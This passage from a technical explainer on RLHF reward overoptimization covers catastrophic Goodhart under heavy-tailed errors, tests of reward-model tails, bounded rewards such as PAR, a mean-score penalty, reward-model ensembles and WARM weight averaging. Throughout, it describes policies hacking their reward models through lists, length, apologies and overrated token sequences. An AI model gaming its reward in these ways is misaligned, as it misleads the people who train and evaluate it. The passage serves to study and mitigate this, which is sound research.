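| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
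| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets its 10 points with less KL divergence by exploiting the reward model less often but more extremely. In the last row, 99,999 out of 100,000 responses come from the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, so the true reward hardly changes unless $V$ also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for $\pi^*$ from the first section doesn't apply here either, because the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

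The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Responses of limited length can have only finitely many scores, so no real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. The result describes reward models whose highest scores are large and common enough to resemble a heavy tail.

If the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and the proxy reward $U$ has a continuous distribution, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward of the optimal policy without limit. Independence is essential, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the result fails without it, even though the error averages zero at every value of $V$.

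In the example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. A response scored exactly can score above 10 only if its true reward is more than ten standard deviations above average. A response with a true reward between −1 and 1 needs an error of 9 to 11 points, or about five standard deviations, which is far more likely. Almost every response that passes a very high threshold therefore has a true reward of at most 1, and raising the threshold further doesn't change this.

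### Tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

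Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found was about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average but was extremely unlikely under that model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points on average, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger search might find one that Starling overrates by more.

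Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. Nor do they prevent overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues observed in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and quality, since features that raise the proxy's error may also make a response worse. If so, most of the overoptimization described so far doesn't come from heavy tails, and bounding the score addresses only part of the problem.

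### What a bound can fix

If all scores lie within a range of width $R$, the optimal policy can't multiply the odds of one response against another by more than $e^{R/\beta}$. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. The overrated one-in-a-million response from the first section would then have a probability of at most 2.2% instead of 99.8%. However, lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 allows the original factor of $e^{20}$, so the bound helps only if developers don't lower $\beta$ to compensate.

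The bound also has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function to the policy's average score. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can make that average very high with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and every near-optimal policy is then about as good as the reference.

Applying a sigmoid to the scores preserves their ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response even when the ranking is wrong. A bound can also introduce errors when large differences are real. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid an enormous loss more than a large one.

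### Rewards that level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, turn the reward model's score into a probability before giving it to the policy. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one from the reference policy:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The bounded score is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response would beat the response it is compared with. A tie scores 0.5, a lead of two points scores 0.88, and a lead of five points scores 0.993. Raising the lead from five points to ten adds less than 0.007. The policy therefore gains much more by improving its weak responses than by raising its best scores further.

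Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 33,000 prompts. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the trained policy's MT-Bench answers out of 10 and to compare its AlpacaEval responses with those of the reference policy.

| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
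| Original score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped near the running average | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on the original score ruined the policy. Clipping the score also ruined it, even though clipped scores are bounded. The clipping limits were one standard deviation above and below the running average, so they probably rose along with the policy's scores. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling of five points reduced reward hacking. The policy trained on ODIN's quality head, which is supposed to ignore length, also had a win rate of zero in the same comparison as the original and clipped scores, and its responses were four times as long as the reference policy's.

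The KL penalty in these experiments was only 0.005 per nat. Suppose an exploit scores ten points above the reference response and an honest answer scores five points above it. The optimal policy would multiply the exploit's odds against the honest answer by $e^{1000}$ under the original scores, but by only 3.8 under PAR. If the honest answer merely ties with the reference response, the factor under PAR is still $e^{100}$, so PAR helps most when the policy can already earn a high score honestly.

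Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to their effect on the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict future reward. Extreme rewards make those predictions harder to learn, and the errors destabilize the policy. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict, but with their settings the limit is a million, so the proof alone explains little. Their experiments are better evidence, because PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

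Another comparison of PAR with the original score used a different dataset and four base models. With the original score, the win rate collapsed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it remained stable with PAR. Neither reward caused a collapse with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. PAR had a limited effect on the quality of the best checkpoint and mainly gave developers a longer period to stop training safely. The comparisons don't match policies at equal KL, so weaker optimization may account for some of the benefit.

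### Keeping the average score near zero

PAR reshapes scores after the reward model is trained, while Hong and colleagues try to prevent extreme scores during training. The norm of the head's weights barely changes, so the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap between two scores mainly by moving the hidden states further apart. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes the norms of the hidden states vary too much, which makes the scores unreliable on unfamiliar responses.

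Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c})+r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

This term penalizes only the average score of the batch, so scores of 100 and −100 cancel out, although Hong and colleagues describe it as a penalty on outliers. The penalty still made the lengths of hidden states more consistent between training and test data, though the formula doesn't fully explain why.

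They tested four alternatives with a gold reward model supplying the labels. The penalized model agreed best with the gold rankings, including on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models. A stricter method, which excluded magnitude from the loss altogether by dividing each score difference by the size of the two scores, did worse than the ordinary loss in every test.

The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models for five passes through the prompts. Gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one.

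They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a stronger dataset and used them to train another 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0% with the penalty and 8.4% without it, compared with 2.6% before reinforcement learning. Response length differed more, averaging 1,337 with the penalty and 2,180 without it on the benchmark's length measure.

The penalty seems to have reduced the reward model's reliance on style without making it more accurate overall. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. On the easy part, where the better response also has the more elaborate style, it fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

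### Combining several scores

An ensemble uses disagreement as a warning. If several reward models learn from the same comparisons but make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

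The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement. This invented example uses three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Fools one model | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Fools all three | 4.0, 3.8, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The mean ranks the response that one model overrates above the good answer, whereas the other two rules rank it below. All three rules rank the response that every model overrates above the good answer. This minimum is the lowest score that any model gives the whole response, unlike the minimum over reasoning steps, which is the score of the weakest step in a solution.

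Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss lets a reward model add any constant to all of its scores for a prompt. If the third model in the example subtracted three points from every response, its ranking would not change, but its score would always be the lowest, so the other two models would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevent this with a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero.

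### Two tests with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues' scaling study. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

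The first experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and reward models with 44 million parameters. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but there was some when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

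Under PPO, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, so they add to the benefit of a larger reward model.

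Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained copy.

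On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimization selected. Two models with different pretraining usually gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16. A model's top-scoring response also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining than from models that didn't. An ensemble made by fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times therefore has members that share some of their errors.

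One summarization test used a larger reward model to measure how often the best of 64 responses beat an ordinary one. Single reward models with 3 billion parameters had an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging the scores of five such models raised it to 87.3% when they shared pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less than whether the models shared pretraining, though taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

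Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and revealed exploits that even separate pretraining didn't prevent. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When they trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble and its members shared all of these tendencies.

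The two papers may disagree partly because they use different data. Randomly reversed labels tend to produce scattered errors, which an ensemble can reduce. Human preferences also contain consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every member can learn the same pattern and extrapolate it in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

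### What more members can and cannot remove

If each member's error has a shared part and an independent part, averaging $n$ members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the independent part by $n$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding result for a policy optimized against the mean of $n$ bounded reward models. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ to that of a policy optimized against the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce.

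A large enough ensemble removes reward hacking if the average over all possible members equals the true reward. But if every possible member overrates lists, a policy trained against even a large ensemble will write too many lists.

The theorem says little about how many members are enough. In the worst case, the constant in the underlying bound is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2r_{\max}/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest score in absolute value. It is about 7.4 when $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, but more than $10^{44}$ when $r_{\max} = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally.

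### Several heads or averaged weights

Running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of running one. A cheaper design puts several linear heads on a single backbone. Taking the mean of these heads adds nothing at scoring time, because

$$\frac1k\sum_i w_i^\top h = \Big(\frac1k\sum_i w_i\Big)^\top h$$

is just another linear head. The minimum and the variance penalty do add something. They lower the score when the hidden state moves in a direction where the heads disagree, much as the pessimistic reward of Zhu and colleagues does when the data cover a direction poorly.

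The apology example shows how much this depends on the heads' starting weights. Its training pairs always raise the weights on facts and apologies equally, so any initial difference between the two weights persists. Suppose one head ends with weights of 0.6 on facts and 0.4 on apologies, and another ends with the reverse. The minimum score is then 2.4 for the response with six apologies and 2.2 for the good answer, so the exploit still wins. If the same data instead produce one head with weights of 0.8 on facts and 0.2 on apologies and another with the reverse, the exploit scores 1.2 and the good answer wins with 1.6, because these heads differ enough to expose the uncertainty.

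*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several complete reward models and averages their weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. Averaging works here because the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and stay close enough to each other, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The averaged model was at least as accurate as the individual models were on average. To make the individual models more diverse, Ramé and colleagues varied the data order and training settings, and started some from earlier checkpoints of the fine-tuned language model.

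Averaging weights can also suppress features that only one copy learned. In a simplified network, a feature's effect on the score is its strength in the backbone times its weight in the head. Suppose one of five copies has memorized a misleading cue, so both numbers are 1 in that copy and 0 in the others. Averaging the five scores keeps one fifth of the cue's effect, while averaging the weights first keeps only $\tfrac15\times\tfrac15$, or one twenty-fifth. This fits Ramé and colleagues' finding that weight averaging reduced the memorization of wrong labels, while averaging scores did not. But if all five copies learned to reward apologies, both methods keep the full effect.

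In summarization experiments, a policy trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the gold reward and delayed its decline but didn't prevent it. WARM also relies on its reward models sharing the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of shared errors. It therefore can't use the kind of diversity they found most effective, which comes from separate pretraining runs.

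Fu and colleagues included WARM in their more recent comparison, using an average of five reward models trained at different learning rates. WARM reached a length-adjusted win rate of 60.7%, while the policy trained with a single reward model collapsed to 0.1%. PAR reached 70.8% with one reward model. The two methods change different parts of the process, so developers could combine them, but the comparison tested each alone.
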